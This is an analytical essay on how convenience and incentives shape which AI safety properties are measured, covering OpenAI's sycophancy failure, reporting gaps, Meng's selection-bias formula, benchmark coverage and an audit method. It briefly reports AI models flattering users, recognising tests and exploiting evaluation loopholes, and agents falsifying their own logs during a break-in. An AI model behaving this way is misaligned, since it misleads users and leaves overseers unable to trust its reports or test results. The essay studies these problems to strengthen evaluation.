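| Expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Research on emotional reliance and on models that mirror users | Not yet part of the launch review |
| Launch test for sycophancy | Did not exist |

OpenAI had an update with good numbers, but had to decide whether to hold it back because some testers had a bad impression of it. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

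The user ratings were a poor check because OpenAI had used the same kind of rating in training. Users may well click thumbs-up when the model praises their rash plans, so a much larger A/B test could have given OpenAI more confidence in the wrong conclusion. Researchers who used Perspective both to filter a model's training data and to grade its output had a similar problem.

OpenAI's account documents that readily available numbers outweighed expert judgement, but it is weaker evidence that convenience determined which numbers were available. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and it does not say that a test would have been too expensive. It says that its reviews of general behaviour were less formal than its reviews of the risks it already tracked, and that some behaviour is hard to quantify. User approval is also a commercial goal, so OpenAI had a reason to trust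 that signal even if a better one had been readily available.

Testing for flattery seems to have been feasible, even if difficult. Anthropic now runs about 4,100 simulated sessions with a model and has another model score them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, one of which is flattery or agreeing too readily. Models were worse graders in early 2025, but even a rough test would have given OpenAI's testers some evidence to weigh against the ratings.

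After the failure, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch reviews and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy or an expert's impression. It also planned pre-release trials with feedback from volunteers. The 14 May 2025 version of the public hub still had no score for sycophancy, 12 days after OpenAI published its account of the failure.

OpenAI later added related tests to its system cards. In October 2025, it published an addendum to the GPT-5 card with new sets of test items, scored by language models. It had first worked with more than 170 mental health experts on conversations with people in distress. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes mental health tests with simulated users who try to provoke bad responses. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, a newer website, lists documents for updates to existing models, such as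 one to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October 2026. In April 2025, OpenAI had not even announced the GPT-4o update in advance. OpenAI made these additions after a public failure, as it did with its monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in, and there is no sign that costs had fallen.

### What developers and outsiders report

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 186 first-party reports from many developers, published at a model's release, and 248 sources from after release. Outsiders produced 211 of the later sources, developers produced 17, and in the other 20 a developer compared its own model with others.

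The researchers scored the reports on seven subjects, using a scale from 0 to 3:

- **0:** no evaluation
- **1:** a vague mention, such as "we check for bias"
- **2:** a concrete result, such as a benchmark score, with little about the method
- **3:** enough detail to understand the result and its context

Under environmental and financial costs, details such as the hardware a developer used earned credit. The scale measures how fully someone reports a test, so a bad test described thoroughly can score 3.

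Reuel and colleagues give averages of 0.77 for first-party reports and 2.64 for third-party evaluations. The 0.77 can't be the average for the 186 release reports. The paper also gives 0.77 for academic developers alone, 0.56 for both industry and non-profits, and 0.36 for governments, so the average across all four groups must be below 0.77. Weighting the paper's quarterly averages by the number of models gives 0.56. The 0.77 may include reports that developers published after release, or it may be a mistake.

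The same weighting gives an average for each subject and year. The last column also includes ten models from before 2022.

| Subject | 2022 (17 models) | 2023 (38) | 2024 (74) | 2025, to September (47) | All (186) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
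| Environmental costs | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Financial costs | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The gap between developers and outsiders is real, but the two averages exaggerate it. The researchers found outside papers by searching for each subject, and a paper about bias naturally describes a test of bias in detail. Few outside papers can have scored zero if their average was 2.64, so that average mostly reflects which subjects outsiders chose to study. A developer's report gets a zero for every subject it leaves out. If it earns the full 3 points on two of the seven subjects and omits the rest, its average is only 0.86 (6 ÷ 7). The difference remains when a regression compares developers and outsiders one subject at a time. Even for the subject with the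 smallest gap, outsiders' odds of a higher score were about nine times developers' odds (e^2.22 ≈ 9.2).

These scores cover social impacts, not safety as a whole. Reuel and colleagues left out companies' joint reports with groups such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute because they deal with other subjects, such as biological weapons. Anthropic could therefore have published a great deal about dangerous capabilities without raising its average score of 0.51 across the seven subjects.

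In September 2025, the team also held anonymous interviews of 45 to 90 minutes with ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers. Ten interviews are too few to show how common any motive is, but they explain some decisions that the published reports do not.

### Separating convenience from incentives

Sensitive content has the highest average in the table, and interviewees gave Reuel and colleagues two explanations for the attention it gets. One said that developers know more about measuring it than about measuring other social impacts. Others pointed to reputation, since companies that buy AI systems worry that a chatbot's toxic replies will embarrass them. Either could raise the average, so the result is consistent with convenience influencing what gets measured but can't show which explanation matters more.

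Environmental costs help to separate the effect of convenience from that of unwelcome results, because developers can record these costs fairly easily but may not like what they show. A developer already knows what hardware it used and for how long, and can earn points on the scale by publishing that. Developers did so in 2022, when the average score was 1.7, but by 2025 the average had fallen to 0.2. Recording hardware use had not become harder, and CodeCarbon, a free program for estimating emissions, was still receiving updates in 2024. If convenience decided what developers publish, environmental reporting should have held up at least as well as reporting on sensitive content.

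One interviewee at a for-profit developer said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing. Another said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". These statements are good evidence of companies' incentives because they are unflattering.

The decline may have other causes. The 2022 average comes from only 17 models, and the mix of developers changed as the number of models grew. But Reuel and colleagues also found that reporting on social impacts declined within individual companies, including Meta, Google and Anthropic. The timing is less clear, because they place the significant fall in environmental reporting after the third quarter of 2023, while the unadjusted averages fell most before then and recovered slightly in late 2024. Lack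 of access may explain some missing emissions figures, since emissions depend on the local electricity supply and some computing providers won't reveal where their data centres are. Developers could still publish their hardware and computing time, but they may withhold these figures because they help competitors estimate how a company trained its model.

Academic and non-profit developers also reported environmental costs in more detail. They usually have less money than companies, so a lack of funds is unlikely to explain why companies don't report these costs. The evidence that incentives contributed to the decline in environmental reporting includes documented reasons given by people in the industry. Convenience explains at most a small part of the decline.

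Reporting on bias fell too, though less sharply. One interviewee said that the subject was not a priority and that the company downplayed it "given the current political climate". Another said that bias depends heavily on context and that no evaluations exist for it. Outsiders regularly publish detailed tests of bias, so the claim that none exist goes too far, but a general test may reveal little about how a model treats people in a particular hospital or bank. The first interviewee documents an incentive at one company, which is not enough to assume that every other company had the same reason, especially as the average rose from 0.3 to 1.1 between the second and third quarters of 2025.

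Privacy scored low every year rather than declining. Reuel and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of reliable methods, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell support this explanation with their finding that privacy scores from different safety benchmarks agreed poorly. Evaluators can test whether a model repeats personal information from its training data, but they don't agree on how to measure privacy as a whole. The difficulty of measuring privacy is therefore the best-supported cause, although legal risk gives developers another reason to say little.

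Reuel and colleagues give the same explanation for working conditions, which only 8% of first-party reports mention, but it is less persuasive here. Measuring the psychological effects of reading abusive text is difficult, but a developer or its contractor can count the workers, list their countries and report their pay with ordinary bookkeeping. Some interviewees said the subject deserved more attention, but none of the reasons they gave shows that these figures were too expensive to collect.

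Some interviewees named practical obstacles. One at a non-profit developer mentioned a lack of research staff for social impact evaluations, and one at a for-profit developer said that designing new frameworks was "incredibly time consuming". These accounts are evidence that convenience affects which tests get run, at least at those developers, but a shortage of staff can't explain why a company withholds a result it already has.

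Outsiders can fill some of these gaps by running their own tests for bias or sensitive content, though they mostly test popular models from the United States and China. They cannot measure moderators' pay or the energy used in training, because only developers and their suppliers have the records.

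## How far selective measurement distorts the picture of safety

When evaluators test what is easy to test and developers publish what suits them, outsiders see only a selection of results. The average of those results can be misleading even if each one is accurate. A formula from survey statistics shows what determines the size of the error.

### The error in a partial average

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived the formula with surveys in mind, where some people answer and others don't:

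average of recorded items − average of all items = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here f is the share of items the researcher recorded, and σ is the standard deviation of all the values, which measures how widely they vary. The symbol ρ stands for the correlation between an item's value and whether the researcher recorded it (1 if so, 0 if not).

The formula needs no assumptions because it only rewrites the difference between the two averages. That difference equals the covariance of value and recording, divided by f. The covariance is their correlation multiplied by their standard deviations, which are σ for value and √(f × (1 − f)) for recording, a yes-or-no variable. Dividing the second standard deviation by f gives √((1 − f) ÷ f).

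Applying this to safety properties can only be an illustration, because nobody has a complete list of properties or knows the failure rates of the unmeasured ones. Suppose there are 20 properties, with failure rates that average 20% and have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. An evaluator measures eight of them, so f is 0.4. If properties with high failure rates are less likely to be among the eight, the correlation is negative. With a correlation of −0.5:

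error = −0.5 × √(0.6 ÷ 0.4) × 15 ≈ −9.2 points

The evaluator reports an average failure rate of about 11%, although the true average is 20%. The 12 unmeasured properties average about 26%.

A positive correlation has the opposite effect and makes the model look worse than it is. If evaluators look for problems and mostly measure properties on which models do badly, a correlation of 0.5 gives a reported average of about 29% when the true average is 20%. The table shows the reported average for other cases with the same true average.

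| Properties measured | Correlation −0.5 | Correlation −0.2 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 5.0% | 14.0% | 26.0% | 35.0% |
| 8 of 20 | 10.8% | 16.3% | 23.7% | 29.2% |
| 12 of 20 | 13.9% | 17.6% | 22.4% | 26.1% |
| 16 of 20 | 16.3% | 18.5% | 21.5% | 23.8% |

Chance alone produces some error. Meng shows that if a researcher picks items at random, the squared correlation averages 1 ÷ (N − 1), where N is the number of items. With 20 properties, a typical correlation is therefore about 0.23 in either direction, and a random choice of eight would typically miss the true average by about 4 points. The 9-point error in the example is only a little more than twice that, so finding it after measuring all 20 properties would be only moderate evidence that the selection was biased.

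The example also gives every property equal weight, so failing to refuse an insult counts as much as helping to make a weapon. The formula assumes that the recorded values are correct, but they may not be. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. If a model behaves better because it recognises a test, the measured failure rate is too low, and this error is in addition to the one from selection.

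### A million records can be worth 250

A larger dataset doesn't necessarily reduce the error. Meng studied a survey of the 2016 US presidential election and estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it in the survey. Even with a correlation this small, an estimate from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 400. The calculated margin of error would still shrink as the survey grew, making the estimate look more precise than it was.

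The problem recurred in 2024. According to *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), estimates of Trump's vote missed the result by more than 10 standard errors in the states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas. The estimates were within the usual margin of error in states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming.

A developer could make the same mistake with records of real use. Suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations, 1% of which contain a harmful reply. The developer estimates this rate from a million conversations that users agreed to share. People may be reluctant to share the conversations that went badly, so suppose the correlation between a harmful reply and sharing is −0.002. Then:

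error = −0.002 × √(0.999 ÷ 0.001) × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ −0.0063

The developer would report a rate of 0.37%, with a margin of error of about 0.01 percentage points either way. A random sample of 250 conversations would have been just as accurate on average, and the developer would have seen from its wide margin of error that the estimate was imprecise.

The correlation is tiny even though users in this example share conversations with harmful replies only about a third as often as other conversations. When f is very small, even strong selection produces a correlation close to zero.

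### What safety benchmarks cover

The share of properties that evaluators measure is easier to study than the correlation. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviews 210 safety benchmarks from papers in machine learning, language and ethics conferences and a preprint library. Five researchers classified the benchmarks in batches and checked each other's work. They found no new patterns after the first 160 and classified the other 50 to make sure.

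Of the 210 benchmarks reviewed, 170 (81%) test only for known risks, using triggers chosen in advance, such as a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 test for new forms of a failure that people already expect. Five cover problems familiar from other fields but often overlooked in safety testing, such as how a model behaves when it receives data unlike its training data. Only two test for failures that nobody had foreseen.

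In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only metric is a pass or fail rate, so a mildly offensive reply can count the same as a dangerous one. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels. In 68% of all the benchmarks, each test is a single exchange.

The reviewers rightly call their exact counts indicative. Stopping when no new patterns appear is a good way to find the kinds of weakness that exist, but it doesn't produce a representative sample. They attribute the focus on known risks partly to prompts that are "optimized for ease of measurement". They inferred this from a consistent pattern, and benchmark designers didn't give it as a reason. The focus also has a scientific explanation, since nobody can write a fixed test for a failure they haven't imagined.

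*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about how designers choose test items. In the study, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks selected from 46,114 conference papers. The designers of 12.3% of these benchmarks chose items only by convenience sampling. The paper says that "another 27.0%" did so in part, which makes 39.3% in total, but later gives 27.0% as the total. Either figure is substantial, though only 8.1% of the benchmarks were about alignment.

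Bean and colleagues illustrate how this can mislead with a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score doesn't predict how it handles larger ones. Benchmark designers also favor easy scoring methods. At least 81.3% of the benchmarks rely partly on exact matches with a stored answer, while 13.0% use human ratings. Bean and colleagues note that multiple-choice answers are easy to score but rarely resemble real use.

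*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares benchmarks against 45 categories of risk taken from eight sets of government rules and 16 company policies. HarmBench covered 26% of the categories, HEx-PHI covered 51%, and SALAD-Bench, which combines eight earlier benchmarks, covered 71%. At least eight categories were missing from all three, including automated decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan.

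*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared six benchmarks with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code lists 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies that matter for large-scale risks. Prandi and colleagues had a language model sort 194,955 questions from the benchmarks into these 22 categories, after checking its judgement against human labels on 597 questions. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's questions concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance, though a question could belong to several categories. No questions concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

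These zeros are less alarming than they look, because the six benchmarks mostly test general knowledge and reasoning, and nobody designed them to detect an AI system escaping control. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks, which are more relevant to AI research. They found only 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but they had left out SecureBio, which they list among the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic use. They acknowledge that they did not examine specialised and confidential evaluations by groups such as METR.

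The sorting has problems too. It counts a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, which inflates the largest category. It also implausibly classifies 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, as measuring a tendency to use capabilities harmfully.

The study supports the narrower conclusion that a company can't show it meets the code by publishing scores on popular public benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues attribute the imbalance to "methodological convenience" and historical concerns, but they don't test either explanation.

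Their counts also show how much the result of Meng's formula depends on what qualifies as "measured". The six benchmarks measure 17 of the 22 categories if one question is enough, but only six categories if each needs at least 1,000 questions. With the same correlation of −0.5 and standard deviation of 15 points, the error would be about 4 points in the first case and 12 in the second.

### Weighting failures by how often they could occur

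A benchmark with 100 prompts on each of four harms gives them equal weight, but users don't ask about the four equally often. The review of 210 benchmarks proposes a correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into a given category. Combined with the model's refusal rate for that category, it gives an estimate of how often, per query, a user makes a request of that kind and the model doesn't refuse. The reviewers illustrate this with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, on the AIR-Bench prompts, and with prevalence from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot queries.

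Their main table contains an error that reverses its most important comparison. It gives a calibrated frequency of 0.0115 for violence and extremism and 0.0012 for sexual content, so violence appears to be about ten times as common. But the formula applied to the rates in the same table gives:

violence and extremism: (1 − 0.806) × 0.0079 ≈ 0.0015

sexual content: (1 − 0.848) × 0.0593 ≈ 0.0090

Sexual content is therefore about six times as common as violence. The mistake probably came from swapping the two categories' refusal rates and results but not their prevalences. The paper's appendix gives refusal rates of 0.806 for sexual content and 0.848 for violence, and its results agree with the formula. The table below gives all three versions as frequencies per 10,000 queries.

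| Category | As printed in the main table | Formula applied to the main table | Appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Violence and extremism | 115 | 15 | 12 |
| Sexual content | 12 | 90 | 115 |

The reviewers' general argument still holds after the correction. Claude 3 Haiku refused between 81% and 98% of the prompts in each category. These rates make the four harms look similar, but their estimated frequencies differ by a factor of about 1,000. A developer who saw only the refusal rates could easily misjudge which failures users encounter most.

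But frequency isn't the same as harm. By the appendix's figures, an unrefused request about self-harm would have to do about 1,000 times as much damage as one for sexual content for the two categories to cause equal harm overall. It might, since answering the first could contribute to a death, while answering the second might produce an explicit story that an adult wanted. The refusal rates also come from prompts that Zeng and colleagues wrote to be clearly risky, while WildChat's categories include milder requests. Multiplying these rates by WildChat's frequencies assumes that the model refuses both kinds of prompt equally often. The reviewers also acknowledge that WildChat has sampling bias.

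They also estimate the cost of failures, using copyright as an example. They multiply a failure rate of 0.6%, a share of risky queries of about 1%, a 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to a legal claim, 3.65 million queries a year and a typical award of $31,591. The expected cost is about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000. But the $31,591 is a geometric mean, which understates the average when a few awards are enormous. If awards follow the bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale that their figures suggest, the average is about 13 times higher, and so is the expected cost. A 0.6% failure rate could therefore mean a minor expense or a serious one, depending on numbers that no safety benchmark reports.

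The right weights also depend on who will use the result. In another example, the reviewers tested chatbots on mental health scenarios involving US teenagers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time in scenarios about a suicide attempt. The reviewers estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's total potential harm was about 14 times Claude Sonnet 5's, because they put ChatGPT's reach among teenagers at 59% and Claude's at 3%. Since ChatGPT's reach is almost 20 times Claude's, the same estimate implies somewhat more potential harm per conversation from Claude. A regulator deciding which company to contact first needs the total, while a parent choosing a chatbot needs the figure per conversation.

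### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Selection can also distort the trend over time if evaluators measure the properties that improve anyway as models become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in *Safetywashing*. They used the term for presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety.

Researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then calculated one capability score per model, using the combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the benchmark results. Finally, they checked whether the models with the highest capability scores also did best on each safety benchmark.

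Ren and colleagues classed two tests as alignment benchmarks whose scores rose closely with capability, with rank correlations of 0.79 for MT-Bench and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so MT-Bench behaved much like another capability test. This is unsurprising because both tests measure which answers people prefer, and people tend to prefer competent ones. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a safety benchmark is good. A test with random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

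The exact figures come from models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral and may not hold for current ones. Later research has focused on other ways a safety score can mislead. Solanke found in 2026 that benchmarks use the label "safety score" for different things, such as not leaking forbidden information or giving safe medical answers. Solanke also describes NESSiE, a benchmark with a metric that requires a model both to withhold forbidden information and to provide permitted information, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. A more capable model may also get a better safety score because it more often recognises that it is being tested.

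Selective measurement can greatly distort a trend. If all 20 properties in the earlier example start with a failure rate of 20%, a more capable model might cut the rate to 10% on the eight that evaluators measure and leave the other 12 unchanged. The reported average would then halve to 10%, while the true average would fall only to 16%.

### Which way the error runs

When convenience determines which safety properties get measured, AI systems can look safer or less safe than they are, depending on whether the easily measured properties have lower or higher failure rates than the rest. There are good reasons to expect either.

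Developers can train their models against public tests, which should lower failure rates on the properties those tests measure. They also have reason to withhold unflattering results. AIR-Bench provides limited evidence that models can do worse on neglected properties. Models most consistently refused requests involving hate speech, which benchmarks have covered for years. Automated decision-making about people, which all three earlier benchmarks had missed, was among the three categories they refused least. When asked whether a customer qualified for a loan, most models gave a decision without warning against relying on it.

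This evidence covers two of 45 categories, and the metric partly explains the result. Refusing to write hate speech is clearly right, but a bank may want a model to assess a loan application. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that refusing everything would not be ideal.

Other practices make models look worse. Researchers often want a test that current models fail, because a test that every model passes can't be used to compare them. Lin and colleagues discarded many TruthfulQA questions that GPT-3 got right, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had got wrong. Some unmeasured properties may also be harmless for now. For example, a model that couldn't copy itself at all would have a failure rate near zero on a test of self-replication.

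Meng notes that researchers can't estimate the correlation from the recorded items alone. Pollsters learn their error when officials count the votes, but AI safety researchers learn theirs only if someone goes back and measures the missing properties. The example of 11% instead of 20% therefore shows how large the distortion could be, but it isn't a basis for correcting published scores.

### When shared tests still allow comparison

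Defenders of convenient, widely used tests can reply that most readers want to compare models, not to know an exact failure rate. If selection lowers every model's score by the same 9 points, the differences between models are still correct. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a response to research that applied Meng's formula to vaccination surveys, makes the related objection that the formula doesn't show whether a biased source can still track a trend and leaves out every kind of survey error except sampling bias.

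The errors cancel in a comparison between models only if selection affects all the models equally. Suppose two models both have a true average failure rate of 20% across the 20 properties. One developer has trained heavily against the eight that evaluators measure, so the correlation between being measured and failure rate is −0.5 for its model. The other developer has not, and the correlation for its model is −0.1. The reported averages are 10.8% and 18.2%, so the first model looks much safer even though the true averages are equal. The comparison would have been fair if both developers had trained against the same tests to the same extent.

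*EvalSafetyGap* notes that a benchmark can give the same score every time while missing part of what it should measure, so repeating a test doesn't reveal the gap. Many scores that look comparable are also not, because metrics with the same name often use different scorers and rules.

Shared tests are most useful for narrow questions. If two models answer the same prompts and the same scorer judges their answers, the results show which model refuses more of those prompts, but not which is safer overall. This comparison can be very helpful to a company that expects similar requests from its customers.

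### What unmeasured properties could change

The lack of a test for a safety property does not show that models are unsafe in that respect. If models that behave well on one property usually behave well on others, results on the measured properties help predict results on the rest. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results partly support this, since the safety benchmarks they studied tended to rank models similarly on different harms. But each benchmark used one scorer for all its harms, which could explain some of that similarity.

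Without such evidence, an evaluator can still calculate how much the missing results could matter. In the example, the eight measured properties have an average failure rate of 10.8%. If the other 12 could have any rate from 0% to 100%, the average for all 20 lies between about 4% and 64%. If the evaluator has good reason to think that none of the 12 rates exceeds 50%, the upper limit falls to about 34%. Measuring four more properties would narrow the first range from 60 points to 40, while adding thousands of prompts on the original eight would not narrow it.

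## How to audit an evaluation programme

An evaluator who wants to narrow that range first has to know which properties are missing. The published scores don't show this, so someone has to audit the tests against a separate list of properties that matter. The audit covers an evaluation programme, meaning all the safety tests that a developer or institute runs on a system, and how it stores and reports the results. The table lists the eight steps in order.

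| Step | Input | Output | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the properties that matter | The system's intended use, past incidents, laws, people it could harm | A dated list, written before anyone looks at the tests | Copying the menu of an existing tool |
| 2. Record each outcome and the stated reason | The list, test reports, interviews | An outcome and a quoted reason for each property | Inventing a reason afterwards |
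| 3. Price every omission | Token prices, wages, time per task | The cost of an adequate test | Pricing only the computation |
| 4. Compare cheap and costly properties | Outcomes and prices | The share measured at each cost level | Choosing the cut-off after seeing the outcomes |
| 5. Rerun a sample | Stored prompts and replies | The change in each result with another scorer, interface, language or token budget | Leaving out an unchanged repeat |
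| 6. Plant marked events | A test environment and a secret list of events | The share that reaches the final count | Planting events that are too easy to spot |
| 7. Imagine losing each outside tool | A list of tools and who controls them | The metrics that would survive | Overlooking tools that are free |
| 8. Publish the gaps and fund the worst | Everything above | A public list, with money and a deadline for the worst gaps | Closing only the cheapest gaps |

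### Listing, recording and pricing

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that answers patients' messages for clinics and can book or cancel appointments. The auditor first lists every way the agent could cause harm, without looking at the company's tests. Kasneci and Kasneci's five layers of neglected hazards are a useful starting point. They cover whether a system represents evidence and uncertainty honestly, whether its permissions hold under attack, whether it stays safe over many sessions, whether the organisation using it can still check and overrule it, and whether it damages the information that everyone relies on. A standard set of single prompts would miss most of these hazards. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method from NIST, the US standards institute, that also starts from an organisation's own objectives.

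Two people can estimate how many important properties they have both missed by listing them separately. Suppose one names 16 properties, the other names 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second person found 12 of the first person's 16, or 75%. If that person also found 75% of all the properties that matter, there are 15 ÷ 0.75 = 20. The two lists together contain 19, so about one is missing. This estimate is too low if both people have the same blind spots, so it helps if one is an engineer and the other works in a clinic. In this example, a receptionist supplies the twentieth property, which is whether staff keep checking the agent's advice.

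The auditor then records whether the company measured each property directly, measured it by proxy, measured it without publishing the result, or did not measure it. The auditor should give the reason for each decision by quoting someone who took part in it. If nobody gave a reason at the time, the auditor should record that, because people can easily come up with a respectable one later.

Next, the auditor estimates the cost of an adequate test for every property, including those the company did measure, because step 4 compares the two groups. Suppose a test of how the agent treats a patient in crisis needs 200 conversations, run five times each, with 50,000 tokens per conversation. At $2 per million tokens, the 1,000 conversations cost $100. If a clinician who earns $100 an hour takes ten minutes to grade each one, grading adds about $16,700. An auditor who priced only the computation would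 mistake this for one of the cheapest tests on the list. The company could also make an omission look reasonable by pricing a more elaborate test than the property needs.

These are six of the 20 entries:

| Property | Outcome | Stated reason | Price of an adequate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives harmful medical advice in one reply | Measured directly | – | $2,500 |
| Insults patients | Measured by proxy, with a toxicity classifier | "It was free" | $1,000 |
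| Gives harmful medical advice in Spanish | Not measured | "Most patients write in English" | $3,000 |
| Cancels the wrong patient's appointment | Measured directly | – | $9,000 |
| Mishandles a crisis over a long conversation | Not measured | "No time before release" | $16,800 |
| Leads staff to stop checking its advice | Not measured | None | $60,000 |

### Comparing cheap and costly properties

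The auditor chose a cost cut-off of $5,000 before seeing the outcomes, and ten properties fall on each side. The company measured 7 of the 10 cheap properties, counting proxies, and 1 of the 10 costly ones.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the company had picked its eight properties at random. There are 125,970 ways to choose 8 properties out of 20. Of these, 1,200 include exactly seven cheap properties, and 45 include eight:

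p = (1,200 + 45) ÷ 125,970 ≈ 0.01

The company's choices are therefore associated with ease of measurement, but the strength of the evidence depends on how the auditor counts. The company measured seven of the easy properties, two of them only by proxy. If the auditor counts those two as unmeasured, the company measured 5 of 10 easy properties and 1 of 10 hard ones, and p rises to 0.07. The test also treats each property as a separate decision. If the company bought one ready-made suite that covers five of the easy properties, it made fewer decisions than the table shows, and the p-value is too small.

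Even a very small p-value would not show that inconvenience caused the omissions, because properties that are inconvenient to measure tend to differ from convenient ones in other ways. They may be harder to define, more likely to produce an embarrassing result, or subject to privacy rules. Suppose nine of the 20 properties, including eight inconvenient ones, have no accepted measurement method, and the company measured none of them. Among the other 11, it measured 7 of the 9 convenient properties and 1 of the 2 inconvenient ones. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time (p = 0.49), so the lack of accepted methods could explain the whole pattern. Inconvenience could still matter, since two inconvenient properties are too few to reveal an effect.

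The auditor can learn more about why a test is missing by offering to pay for it. If the company refuses, or accepts but withholds the result, money was probably not the main obstacle.

### Rerunning a sample

Once the comparison has shown which properties the company measured, the auditor repeats some of the tests with a different scorer, interface, language or token budget to check whether the measurements depend on convenient settings.

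Encarnación and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 197 questions from each benchmark to have an 80% chance of detecting what they define as a small difference in accuracy, such as a fall from 90% to about 83%. That is enough to compare one sample with a fixed rate, but comparing two separate samples takes about 390 questions in each. Asking the same questions under both conditions can reduce that number.

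In the clinic example, the agent gave harmful advice in 8 of 200 replies, or 4%. If the rate is 5% in an unchanged repeat, 6% in the clinics' own app and 12% in a Spanish version, the first two could easily differ from the original by chance, but the Spanish rate is about three standard errors higher. If a second scorer flags 18 of the original 200 replies, the two scorers must disagree on at least ten, and a clinician can read the disputed replies and decide which scorer is right. Token budgets matter more for the booking test, in which the agent works through many steps.

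These reruns require five new sets of replies, because the second scorer can use the original ones. The five sets cost about $2 before scoring for 200 short questions at 1,000 tokens each, and about $1,840 for 200 agent tasks at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average price.

Changing one setting at a time can miss interactions between settings. For example, web search reversed which ChatGPT interface did better on SafetyBench. Testing every combination of four settings, with two options each, takes 16 runs. Eight of these runs, carefully chosen, can still isolate each setting's own effect when pairs of settings interact.

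### Planting marked events

An incident can be lost at any of the five steps that lead to a published figure: capture, storage, search, reading and counting. The auditor measures these losses by creating incidents on purpose.

A script cancels the wrong person's appointment 20 times in a copy of the booking system that contains only invented patients. The auditor keeps a secret list of the patient numbers and times. Suppose the logs capture and keep 18 of the events, a search finds 16, and readers recognise 14. If the company's metric is the share of patients who got an appointment, the 14 will not be counted as harmful acts. The company would need a new metric to count them, however good its logs were.

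If the company does count wrongful cancellations, it recovers 14 of the 20 planted events, or 70%. If it also found 7 real incidents, the best estimate of the true number is 7 ÷ 0.7 = 10. With only 20 planted events, the 95% confidence interval for the recovery rate runs from 46% to 88%, so the true number could be from 8 to 15. The auditor removes the planted events before the company publishes its total.

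This estimate assumes that the planted events are as hard to find as real ones. A patient called "Test Patient" would be easy to spot, so only the secret list should identify which events were planted. A script also can't show whether the agent falsifies its own logs, as some agents did in the Hugging Face break-in. To detect that, the auditor would need a second record that the agent can't change.

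### Losing an outside tool

The auditor next lists every tool that another organisation controls, including scorers, datasets, test software and model interfaces, and asks what the company could still do without each one. Suppose a commercial judge model grades five of the clinic agent's eight measured properties. If the provider retired it, the company would keep its old scores but could not grade a new version of the agent the same way. While the judge is still available, the company can prepare cheaply by choosing a replacement it can store and grading the same few hundred replies with both.

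A tool can also remain available after its owner loses interest in it. Hartmann and colleagues point out that in 2022 Meta transferred Dynabench, a platform for building benchmarks, to the non-profit MLCommons instead of closing it. They have asked Jigsaw to release the separate language versions of the Perspective model and its instructions to the people who labelled the data, which would let researchers keep studying Perspective after it closes.

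### Publishing the gaps and paying for the worst

The published list should give the reason for each gap and the cost of closing it. For each gap the company intends to close, the list should also name the person responsible and a deadline. One entry might read: "We have not measured harmful advice in Spanish because most patients write in English. Measuring it would cost $3,000. The head of testing will report a result by March."

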